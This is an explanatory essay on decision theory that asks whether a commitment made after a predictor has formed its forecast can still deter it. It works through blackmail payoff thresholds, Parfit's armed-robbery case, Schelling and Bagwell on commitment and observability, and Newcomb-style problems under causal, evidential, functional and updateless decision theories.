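# Can a commitment made after the prediction deter a predictor?

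## The threat game and the order of events

In game theory and decision theory, a precommitment is a step that binds an agent in advance to a course of action, often so that others will treat it differently. Blackmail is a common example. A blackmailer has little reason to take trouble and risk over someone who will certainly refuse to pay, so anyone who can commit to refusing before a blackmailer comes along has good reason to do so. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied imagines a near-perfect predictor who knows an embarrassing secret, wants $100 for keeping it, and goes to the small expense of making a threat only after predicting payment. Schmied writes that everyone agrees a person who can precommit to refusing before any of this happens should do so.

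With the order changed, a man resolves never to pay only after a blackmailer has studied him for months and formed a view of what he would do under pressure. The blackmailer hasn't yet acted on that view. Whether the resolve can still protect the man depends on what the blackmailer stands to lose, and on whether he hears of the resolve or saw it coming. A small model makes both factors easier to analyze.

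### What a threat is worth

The target is the agent that may face a threat, and the threatener is the party that decides whether to make one. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion feasible, gives the usual order of events. If the threatener makes a threat, the target gives in or refuses, and the threatener then carries out the threat or drops it. For simplicity, assume that the threatener always carries out the threat after a refusal. Let G be the threatener's gain if the target gives in, and C its loss if the target refuses, including losses from carrying out the threat and any risk of arrest.

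If the threatener puts the chance of giving in at p, the threat is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average, and staying away is worth zero. So a threat pays when

p > C / (G + C).

The right-hand side is the capitulation threshold. If G = 20 and C = 5, the threshold is 5/25, or 0.2. If the target gives in three times out of ten, the threatener expects 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 and makes the threat. If the target gives in one time out of ten, the expected payoff is −2.5, and the threatener doesn't make it. The target can therefore deter the threat without a perfect record of refusal, as long as the threatener thinks its chance of giving in is below 0.2.

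How the target looks to the threatener matters because p is the threatener's estimate. If the target becomes immovable overnight but the threatener still estimates p at 0.6, the threatener will still make the threat.

The target has a threshold of its own. Daniel Ellsberg, who later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, worked it out in the 1950s under the name "critical risk", and Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, goes through an example. Complying costs the victim 20. Resisting costs 100 if the threatener punishes it and nothing if he doesn't. The victim should therefore comply whenever the chance of punishment is above 20/100, or one in five. (That this is 0.2 again is an accident of the numbers.) Putting Casselman's figures for the victim next to the ones above for the threatener gives the whole game:

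| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | +20 | −20 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries it out | −5 | −100 |

The target's column shows why anyone would want to commit. Once a believable threat has arrived, the target does better by 80 if it pays than if it refuses. But a target whom everybody expects to refuse never gets the threat and loses nothing. A threatener who understands the table also knows that a target can easily make an ordinary promise to refuse, but would be worse off keeping it once the threat arrived.

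Threateners have a similar problem, since carrying out the threat leaves them worse off too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, called this a built-in implausibility and listed four ways around it: bind yourself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, which is easiest for people who really are irrational. Binding and forfeits work just as well for a target who wants to make a refusal credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States' public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists. A government with such a policy loses credibility if it pays, so its credibility serves as the forfeit.

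### Refusing and hitting back

A target can also raise the threshold without changing p. Suppose that if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target retaliates and the threatener loses a further R = 15. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that if the retaliation is certain, the situation is the same as one with no counter-threat and an original threat that costs more to carry out. So C becomes C + R, and the threshold rises to 20/40, or 0.5. A target who gives in three times out of ten was worth threatening before, but now the threatener expects 6 − 14 = −8 from the attempt.

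A commitment to refuse lowers p but doesn't change the threshold. A counter-threat raises the threshold, so a target who has one can stay safe while still being rather likely to pay. A target can have either without the other, though they are easy to confuse because people call both "commitments". The threatener may also doubt a counter-threat, because retaliating usually leaves the target even worse off after it has already lost.

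In the essay's example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The threat is worth making if she thinks the probability that Bob will send the money is above 500/1,500, or one-third. Bob then gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in reply, Alice stands to lose $2,500 and her threshold rises to 2,500/3,500, about 0.71, even though Bob has said nothing about whether he would pay.

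The threshold of 0.5 in the game with G = 20 assumes that retaliation is certain. If the target retaliates only half the time, retaliation adds 7.5 to the threatener's expected loss from a refusal, and the threshold falls to about 0.38. The essay also mentions a harsher policy of punishing the threat itself, whatever happens afterwards. The threatener then loses R even when the target gives in, so the threshold becomes (C + R)/(G + C), or 0.8 with the same figures, and no threat is profitable once R is as large as G.

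All of this assumes that C is above zero, which isn't always true. Carrying out a threat can give the threatener a reputation for ruthlessness, which makes the next victim easier to frighten. According to the essay, members of the mafia may gain respect this way. If the reputation is worth more than the threatener loses by carrying out the punishment, C is negative, and the threatener gains even when the target is sure to refuse. Committing to refuse can't deter such a threatener, however early the target does it, but a counter-threat might. According to the essay, these side effects probably hurt the threatener more often than they help, but this is far from clear.

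### The timeline

The threatener needs an estimate of p from somewhere. A predictor is a party that forecasts the target's response and acts on the forecast, and in most of the cases to come the predictor and the threatener are the same party. Events then run in this order:

1. Snapshot: the predictor collects the information about the target that it will work from. This could be a copy of a program, or just a long acquaintance.
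2. Possible commitment: the target binds itself, or makes up its mind, or does neither.
3. Targeting decision: the predictor settles whether to threaten or attack.
4. Threat: the target learns of it.
5. Response: the target gives in or refuses, and the threatener acts accordingly.

Precommitment means binding oneself before the snapshot. The predictor's information then includes the commitment, so the case is not puzzling. Postcommitment means committing after the snapshot. It normally happens at step 2 but can happen later, and a good deal depends on how much later. For example, a householder might try to bind himself when the robber is already in the hall.

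Postcommitment comes in two forms. The first is late binding, a real step that removes the option of giving in or attaches a penalty to it. The man with the blackmailer could put his savings into a trust that he can't draw on, or sign a contract under which he forfeits a large sum if he ever pays. The second is acting as if committed. The man takes no binding step, but when the demand comes he refuses, because he reasons that it would have been best to have committed to refusing. Writers on internet forums sometimes call this "post-committing", but the term is informal and loose, so a writer who uses it may or may not have a binding step in mind.

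Late binding is easy to recognise, but acting as if committed is harder to recognise because, until a threat arrives, it looks the same from outside as doing nothing. Chris_Leong's *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, offers a test that helps with both. Even without a contract or ceremony, a commitment affects a predictor if the predictor can read it, and it binds the agent if the agent in fact follows through.

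The same entry separates formal from effective precommitment. Formal precommitment means taking legible steps, such as making a public statement, putting down a deposit or rewriting one's own source code. Effective precommitment relies on determinism. If the world is deterministic, an agent was always going to do whatever it ends up doing, and an observer with enough detail could have predicted it. On that view, if a man refuses on Friday, it was already true on Monday, when the blackmailer took his notes, that he would refuse, so his resolve wasn't late. One of the main disagreements in this area is whether this is a real insight or a play on the word "commitment". In practice, the answer depends a lot on what the blackmailer could tell from his notes.

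### Three kinds of predictor

A static predictor judges the target only as it was at the snapshot. If the target was soft in March, the predictor still treats it as soft in June, regardless of what the target has done since.

A foreseeing predictor has the same old information but uses it to predict what the target will do later, including any commitment the target will make. One of the blackmail problems in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) includes such a predictor, who has an old copy of a program and knows that the program will get a chance to modify itself before the blackmailer decides.

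A watching predictor keeps collecting information until the targeting decision. If a late commitment leaves a visible trace, the predictor can observe it and doesn't have to foresee it.

When the target signs a late contract, a watching predictor finds out and lowers its estimate of p. A foreseeing predictor completed its forecast before the target did anything, so the signing can't have caused the forecast. The two match because both follow from what the target was like at the snapshot. This difference is central to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, which describes an agent that reforms itself by writing a successor. The successor cooperates with predictors who examined the successor itself, but goes back to the old behaviour with a predictor who examined the original agent and worked out from it what the successor would be like.

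Schmied thinks that human beings practically never meet a foreseeing predictor, because nobody has been modelling their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. That seems right for the near-perfect predictors of the thought experiments, but a threatener in the game above doesn't need to be nearly that accurate. With G = 20 and C = 5, it only has to judge whether the chance of payment is above one in five, and an old business partner could probably do that. The partner might even guess that the target will resolve in the meantime not to pay, and then pay anyway.

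These predictors need not be infallible, since a fairly reliable forecast is enough to make a policy of refusal worthwhile for the target. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares a target and a predictor's model of it to two calculators working on the same sum. Even if one occasionally malfunctions, its display is still good evidence about the other's. Suppose the predictor foresees the target's response correctly 90% of the time and threatens whenever it foresees payment. A target who always pays is threatened 90% of the time and, with the figures in the table, loses 18 on average. A target who always refuses is threatened only when the predictor is wrong, and loses 10 on average. The two policies lose the same amount when the predictor is right five times in six. Below that accuracy, a refuser loses more from the predictor's mistakes than it gains from deterrence.

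### Questions to put to every case

With the timeline and the predictors in place, the man and his blackmailer stop being a riddle and become a case with some facts missing. Three questions bring out the facts:

- Is the targeting decision still open?
- Does the predictor learn of the commitment, or foresee it?
- Would the predictor then change course?

If the predictor has already made the targeting decision, a new commitment can't change it, and can help only if the predictor foresaw it when deciding. If the decision is still open but the predictor is static, the target can bind itself and still be threatened, and it will then have given up the option of paying. The question about changing course is the easiest to forget. A predictor can know about the commitment and still go ahead, because C is negative for it or because it has also bound itself.

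### Four ways of choosing

The main theories of choice differ on whether a rational agent would make a late commitment, even though the facts of a case determine what the commitment would achieve. Under all of these theories, a rational agent maximises expected utility, but they differ on what the agent should imagine changing when it compares its options.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the standard view in much of academic philosophy and economics. An agent that follows it picks the act with the best causal effects and holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence of outcomes on acts as "causal rather than merely evidential". The agent will therefore willingly bind itself before the predictor takes the snapshot, but sees no way to influence the snapshot once it is finished.

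Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the act that would be the best news. It judges each act by how well things are likely to have gone if it performs that act, counting every correlation between the act and the outcome, whether or not the act causes the outcome.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. It asks which output would be best, supposing that anyone else who computes the procedure gets the same output. A good predictor computes it when modeling the agent, so an FDT agent who considers refusing also supposes that the predictor expected the refusal.

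An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A policy here is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. Wei Dai built a decision theory around this idea, and LessWrong's wiki entry on it, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes such an agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make.

An agent can choose whole policies while still counting only causal effects, so updateless choice doesn't require FDT, though the two overlap and people often mention them together. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that works this way. It refuses to pay a blackmailer who has read its program, but still pays one who is working from an old copy.

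## An armed robbery: committing after the adversary has arrived

Causal, evidential, functional and updateless agents may disagree about a commitment that the predictor will never see, but they have much less to disagree about when the predictor is in the room, watching and still able to change his mind. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a case like this, which he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery".

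A man breaks into a house and hears the owner phoning the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to get there. The robber orders the owner to open the safe where he keeps his gold. He says he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he has the gold within five minutes.

Both obvious responses are dangerous. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber still has a reason to kill the whole family, because any of them could give the police the make and number of his car. If the owner ignores the threat, the robber may well shoot one child to show that he means it. But the owner remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on threats and bargaining by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960), and he has a drug at hand that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some before the robber can stop him, and within seconds he is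 plainly out of his mind. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the owner cries out that it is agony and asks the robber to go on.

### Why the threats stop working

The robber was relying on a connection between what the owner cared about and what he would do, and the drug breaks that connection. The owner still loves his children and the torture still hurts, but the robber can no longer use either to get the safe open. In the threat game, p is now close to zero. With G = 20 and C = 5, a robber who put the chance of getting the gold at 0.6 expected to gain 10 by pressing on. If he now puts it at 0.05, he expects to lose 3.75, so he does better to leave before the police arrive.

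The drug also reduces the other danger, because the robber is less likely to believe that a man in this state would write down the number of the car, and so has less reason to kill him. This benefit is only partial, since the children are still sane and can presumably read a number plate. Handing over the gold would not have made the family safe, because the owner could not make a promise of silence believable. Schelling discusses the same difficulty between a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly keep quiet. He suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, do something of that kind in front of the kidnapper.

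While the drug lasts, the owner may hurt himself or his children, though he has no gun, and Parfit thinks this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber will kill them all. The owner also loses the ability to open the safe, but this matters less than usual because opening it probably wouldn't have saved anyone. An ordinary blackmail victim who binds himself and still gets threatened gives up a much more valuable option.

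Parfit uses the story to argue that taking the drug is rational even though what the owner does under its influence is irrational, a combination he calls "rational irrationality". He therefore rejects the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. Parfit (2001) later pressed a similar point against the philosopher David Gauthier. For deterrence, though, it hardly matters whether the owner's behaviour is rational, because he can't reconsider it. A sane man who had only resolved to refuse would have to choose refusal again with a gun pointed at his child, and the robber could reasonably doubt that he would.

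In the timeline of the threat game, the owner acts very late, after the robber has made his threat. But the robber still has to decide whether to shoot, and he has to decide more than once because he threatened to kill the children one by one. He is also watching the owner, so the drug can cause him to revise his prediction of what the owner will do. An agent who follows causal decision theory can therefore approve of taking the drug without any special theory of prediction.

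### Changing one condition at a time

The owner's plan can easily fail. The robber might shout his demands from the hall and never notice the change. He would then carry on as before, even though nobody can now give him what he wants.

Or the robber notices but thinks the owner is acting. That would be a reasonable suspicion, since a sane man in the owner's position would have good reason to act mad. Suppose the robber thinks a drugged man would never open the safe, but a man who was pretending would open it six times in ten. If q is the robber's confidence that the drug is real, his estimate of p is 0.6 × (1 − q), which falls below the threshold of 0.2 once q is above two-thirds. So he has to be fairly well convinced that the drug is real, though not certain. Torturing the owner is a good way for him to find out whether it is.

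The drug can also fail to deter the robber if he has a boss outside who will kill him if he neither gets the gold nor carries out his threat. The robber may see the drug work, believe in it completely and shoot anyway, because backing down is now his worst option. This is the most serious of the four failures, since improving the drug or making its effects easier for the robber to see would not fix it.

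Finally, the robber may act before the drug takes effect. Parfit's drug works within seconds and the deadline is five minutes away. With a drug that took ten minutes, a child could be dead before the robber saw any reason to stop, and a robber who recognised the bottle would have a reason to hurry. The drug also has to last until the police arrive. If it wore off after five minutes, with the police still ten minutes away, the robber could wait and start again.

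### Schelling's conditions

*The Strategy of Conflict* already mentions drugging one's brain to evade extortion, along with getting one's assets legally impounded and breaking the hand one signs checks with. Schelling argues that such a step influences the other side only if it is credible, the other side learns of it, and it comes before the other side has committed itself.

He points out that the surest way to make a claim credible is to make it true. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who has seen the bet can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

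The penalty has to be large enough to make refusing the better choice. In the threat game, this takes a forfeit above 80, because the target loses 20 by paying the threatener and 100 by refusing. With a forfeit of 50, paying would cost the target only 70 in all. A bet is also weak because the seller can find the third party and offer him a small sum to call it off. The robber can't do anything similar, because nobody can release the owner from a drug he has already swallowed.

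As an example of communicating a commitment, Schelling mentions trucks that carry a sign saying the driver can't control the alarm and lock system. The lock keeps a thief out of the truck, but the sign gives him a reason not to threaten the driver. In Schelling's view, making a commitment that the other side doesn't know about gives up flexibility needlessly, and a secret system for nuclear retaliation has the same defect.

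Schelling uses the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" to explain why timing matters. The two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. A commitment works by leaving the other party with the last chance to prevent the damage, so that he must give way or accept it. This can't work on someone who has already lost that chance. Schelling therefore says that the time to show obstinacy is before the threat is made, and that being out of town when a messenger brings the threat does no good if the sender is already committed to it.

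Parfit's owner doesn't break this rule, even though he reaches for the bottle after hearing the threat. Schelling counts a threat as made only when the threatener commits himself to it, and the robber hasn't done that. The timing therefore depends on whether the threatener can still back down, however many threats he has uttered.

### How clearly does the other side have to see?

Schelling wanted commitments to be unambiguously visible. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when they are very slightly ambiguous, and found that the advantage of moving first disappears. His example has a leader, who moves first, and a follower. Each chooses between S and C, named after Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled competition between firms. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs, with the leader's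 first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The numbers come from economics, but the robbery has much the same structure. For the owner, S means taking the drug and C means staying sane. For the robber, S means leaving and C means pressing on. The owner would most like to stay sane and have the robber leave. His second choice is to take the drug and have the robber leave, which he prefers to staying sane and facing the threats. The robber wants to leave if the owner is drugged and to press on if he isn't.

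If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays C, because C gives him 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays C too, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly, the follower will answer S with S and C with C, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

Now suppose that the follower sees the wrong move one time in a hundred. Then there is no equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither player would want to change alone, in which the leader always plays S. In such an equilibrium the follower would know the leader's plan, so if he saw a C, he would assume it was an error and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6. The same is true if the error is one in a million. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning plans without any randomizing, the leader plays C and the follower plays C whatever he sees,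 so the leader gets 4 again.

The leader can't benefit from committing here because a follower who is already sure of the leader's move has no reason to act on what he sees. The follower's poor eyesight isn't really the problem. If he simply acted on what he saw, the leader would get 4.98 on average from S and 4.02 from C, and would willingly commit.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomize. If the chance of error is ε, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for a similar game that also fit Bagwell's payoffs. With ε = 0.01, the leader plays S 99 times in 100. When the follower sees a C, either the leader played S and the signal was wrong, or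 the leader played C and the signal was right. Each has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, so they are equally likely, and the follower expects 2.5 from either reply. He can therefore randomize, and in equilibrium he answers an apparent C with S with probability

(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε),

or about 0.49. This makes the leader indifferent between his own two moves, each of which gives him about 4.99. He has recovered almost the whole advantage. The occasional C is what keeps the follower looking, so the leader's commitment works because it is slightly unreliable. Turocy computes that a high-commitment equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

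Errors in observation also matter less in the robbery than in Bagwell's game, because the robber hasn't worked out the owner's plan in advance. Suppose that on entering the house he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner will drug himself, and that he mistakes sanity for madness, or the reverse, one time in a hundred. If the owner then looks mad, the robber should be about 92% sure that he has really taken the drug, well above the two-thirds he needed earlier. A robber who was already certain that the owner would take the drug would learn nothing by looking.

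Bagwell's argument also requires a commitment that leaves whoever makes it worse off even when it succeeds, as the drug does. A blackmail target might instead be able to bind itself for free. If the blackmailer expects the target to be bound and stays away whatever he sees, the target gains nothing by secretly remaining unbound, so deterrence survives the noise even in pure strategies. But the target gains nothing by binding itself either, so a small legal fee for doing so would be enough to undo the deterrence.

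The mixed equilibrium isn't the only one, so players might not end up playing it. Van Damme and Hurkens defend it with a theory of how to select among equilibria. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, examined populations of players who gradually learn or imitate. Nearly all of the processes they studied could settle on the outcome in which moving first gives no advantage, and that outcome was typically the only long-run result.

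People did better in a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller, in which 20 student leaders played five rounds at each of three noise levels, with a new opponent each time. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, so only the early rounds roughly matched Bagwell's prediction. With no noise, it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed to boredom. Five rounds can't show what would happen in the long run, but they suggest that a little noise needn't stop people from committing or others from responding.

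A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small observation cost can eliminate the value of commitment among fully rational players, though the value returns if they are only boundedly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value when the follower can choose how much to spend on a more precise signal. A blackmailer faces such a cost if he would have to hire a lawyer to find out about his victim's contracts, but Parfit's robber does not, because he can see the owner reeling about the room.

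## Newcomb's problem: choosing one box after the prediction is made

Parfit's robber could still change his plans when the drug took effect, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor has already made its prediction when the agent decides. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969. The problem involves no threat, so it isolates the question of timing.

An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. It forecasts correctly for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

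One-boxers therefore get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Two-boxers always get the $1,000, and they also get the million when the predictor is wrong, so they average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that one-boxers get more on average at any accuracy above 50.05%.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's decision whether to fill the opaque box corresponds to the decision whether to target the agent in the threat game. The predictor has already made it by the time the agent chooses. An agent who first resolves to take one box when standing in front of the boxes will therefore find the opaque box full only if the predictor foresaw that resolve.

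### Binding oneself beforehand

According to Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, it is uncontroversial that an agent who knows it will face Newcomb's problem should commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made, if it can. Even a CDT agent agrees that it should make this early commitment.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem into two stages. In the first, which lasts until the predictor has gathered its information, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess thinks the agent should commit to one-boxing. In the second, Burgess thinks the evidence unequivocally supports taking both boxes.

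This advice is awkward to follow, since the same person has to go through both stages. Schwarz answers that binding turns one's future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision in front of the boxes. A rational agent might therefore take one box without having rationally decided to. Someone who only resolves to take one box can still change his mind, and a good predictor will foresee this. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this to the toxin puzzle, where a person has a reason to intend something but no reason to do it.

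Two-boxers can want to become one-boxers before the prediction and still deny that one-boxing is rational. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) explains their reasoning with an analogy. If a predictor paid millions to people who believed that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring that belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false.

### The examination room and the deliberation room

Neal makes the order of events concrete by using two rooms. The predictor studies the participant in an examination room, then makes its forecast and fills the boxes. The participant then enters a deliberation room, with pencil and paper and plenty of time. He may have thought about the problem before, and he is free to change his mind, but nothing he thinks in the second room can affect what is in the boxes.

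Making a commitment after the prediction doesn't help the participant either. He could sign a contract at that point to forfeit $10,000 if he touches the transparent box. Taking the $1,000 would then leave him $9,000 worse off, but the contents of the opaque box would stay the same.

Carlsmith ultimately favors one-boxing but gives two vivid examples of the causal case for taking both boxes. In the first, a friend who can see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whether it is full or empty. In the second, the predictor was your great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for your eighteenth birthday. He is long dead, and you can see $1,000 through the glass, so it seems odd to leave the money there.

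One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. The usual reply is that the predictor gave two-boxers worse options. Two-boxers nearly always choose between nothing and $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. On this view, two-boxers take the larger amount available to them, and one-boxers end up richer despite giving up $1,000.

Neal also describes how a real predictor could work without reading minds. It could sort people into categories by traits such as education and hometown, and use statistics on how people in each category have chosen. Common causes, such as books that the participant and his neighbours have all read, would then link his choice to the forecast. Neal compares this to a standard example in which a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees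 that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in that case, even though smoking is a sign of the lesion. For the same reason, Neal says, the participant should take both boxes.

Whether a late decision to take one box helps depends on how the predictor makes the prediction. In a story by Viger, Hoefer and Viger, which Neal discusses, a predictor called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that philosophy students like her overwhelmingly take both boxes in the story, so she could have worked out beforehand that the opaque box was empty. If she had decided at the last moment to take only that box, she would have got nothing. Cassandra may be right about 99% of contestants without knowing which philosophy students will change their minds.

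Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball is already in the air. They argue that a rational person's choice has to fit with the rest of her psychology over time, so the choice and the prediction have a common source. This is a fair description of someone who has been heading towards one-boxing for years. But, as Neal objects, people sometimes reconsider a settled view and reach the opposite conclusion, and the golf comparison doesn't explain why they shouldn't do so after the prediction is made.

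### Acting as if committed

An FDT agent takes one box because it assumes a good predictor will have predicted its choice. An EDT agent also takes one box, because doing so is evidence that the box contains the million. The two agents choose differently when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million there, would take only that box.

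Suppose the agent sees the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and now an EDT agent does too, because its choice can't give it new evidence about something it can already see. An FDT agent takes only the million and leaves the $1,000. As Schwarz explains in a critique of the theory, such an agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended taking both boxes, rather than what would happen if it took both. If FDT did recommend that, the predictor would probably have left the second box empty.

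MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate what this is worth with a 99% accurate predictor. CDT and EDT agents average $11,000. Either would accept an offer to bind itself beforehand to one-boxing on seeing a full box, because its average would rise to $990,010. (The extra $10 comes from the one time in a hundred when the second box is empty and the agent is free to take the $1,000.)

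They then consider an agent that never committed to one-boxing. When it sees the million, it realises that it would have liked to commit, and acts as if it had. There is a 99% probability that the predictor foresaw this, so the agent does as well as one that made a real commitment.

MacDermott and colleagues show that, to take one box, the agent must both choose a whole decision rule instead of a single act and stop treating what it observes as given. If it chooses a rule but treats the full box as settled, it will go back to taking both boxes. An updateless agent that counts only causal effects makes both changes, so it takes one box too, because its decision rule is one of the causes of the prediction.

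The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the predictor is as accurate about people who change their minds at the last moment as about everyone else. That might be true of a foreseeing predictor, but it isn't true of Cassandra, and her contestant would gain nothing by acting as if committed. A two-boxer can also accept the figures and point out that $990,010 is an average over everyone who follows the rule, including those who find an empty box, and that the agent in front of the full box already knows it isn't one of them.

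### A causal reasoner who might be the simulation

A CDT agent may have a causal reason to one-box. Neal thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology. Suppose a mind depends on how a system functions and not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be a conscious being with the same thoughts as the participant, and a person wondering which boxes to take couldn't tell which of the two he was.

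If the agent is the predictor's simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates what this implies. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation, one-boxing is better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever that chance is above one in 1,001. This agent isn't relying on a late commitment, because it may be choosing before the predictor fills the box.

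The argument works only if the simulated person cares how much money the real one gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, since the two are nearly identical and neither knows which he is. But a CDT agent that cared only about its own fate would take both boxes, because its choice wouldn't affect its fate if it were the simulation. And if simulations aren't conscious, a conscious participant knows that he is real, and Neal thinks he should then treat the forecast as he would treat one based on categories.

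The argument can also work with a much less accurate predictor. Cooper and colleagues describe one that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, so it is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should put its chance of being the simulation at one-quarter or one-third. A CDT agent expects to gain about $249,000 by one-boxing if the chance is one-quarter, and about $333,000 if it is one-third.

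Cooper and colleagues then consider more general problems, in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, including any randomizing it does. They prove that if this dependence is smooth (differentiable), the agent can adopt beliefs about where it might be located under which CDT allows the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. CDT allows a policy if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it on a single occasion.

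Other policies may pass the same test, and some of them are bad. In one example, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both would do better by cooperating. Its opponent is a twin whose behaviour partly tracks its own. CDT allows the best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, but also the worst, cooperating about 36% of the time. The result also depends on smoothness. If a tiny change in the agent's policy can make something else change abruptly, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead a CDT agent to the best policy.

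The simulation argument loses its force if the predictor works from something like DNA taken at birth. Cooper and colleagues note that a CDT agent that doesn't suspect it is a simulation would then two-box even if it could commit itself at any time after birth, because no commitment could change the sample. A DNA test also gives the agent little reason to suspect this, since the test doesn't require anyone to run through the agent's reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with any prediction that is sure to match its action, but believing that one may be a laboratory result requires a lot of philosophical argument.

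### Bomb

In the transparent version, an agent that acts as if committed gives up $1,000 it can see. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes a case called Bomb in which such an agent would lose its life instead. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because it forecast that the agent would take Right. If it had forecast Left, it would have put no bomb there. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one else will ever respond to what it does.

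An FDT agent takes Left even though it is looking at the bomb. Suppose the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. Taking Right would be the better policy only for someone who valued their life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

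MacAskill proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that anyone certain of what each option will bring should pick the best one. An FDT agent violates this principle in Bomb, but also in the transparent Newcomb problem, where it takes $1,000,000 when it could take $1,001,000. Bomb therefore adds little logically, but it makes the loss from violating the principle much harder to dismiss.

Defenders of FDT reply that we shouldn't judge a policy by the one case in a trillion trillion where it fails, just as we shouldn't judge a refusal to buy lottery tickets by the ticket that would have won. This is a good defence of choosing the policy in advance, but a weaker defence of sticking to it, because the agent now knows that the policy has failed, while someone who turns down a lottery ticket doesn't know the winning number.

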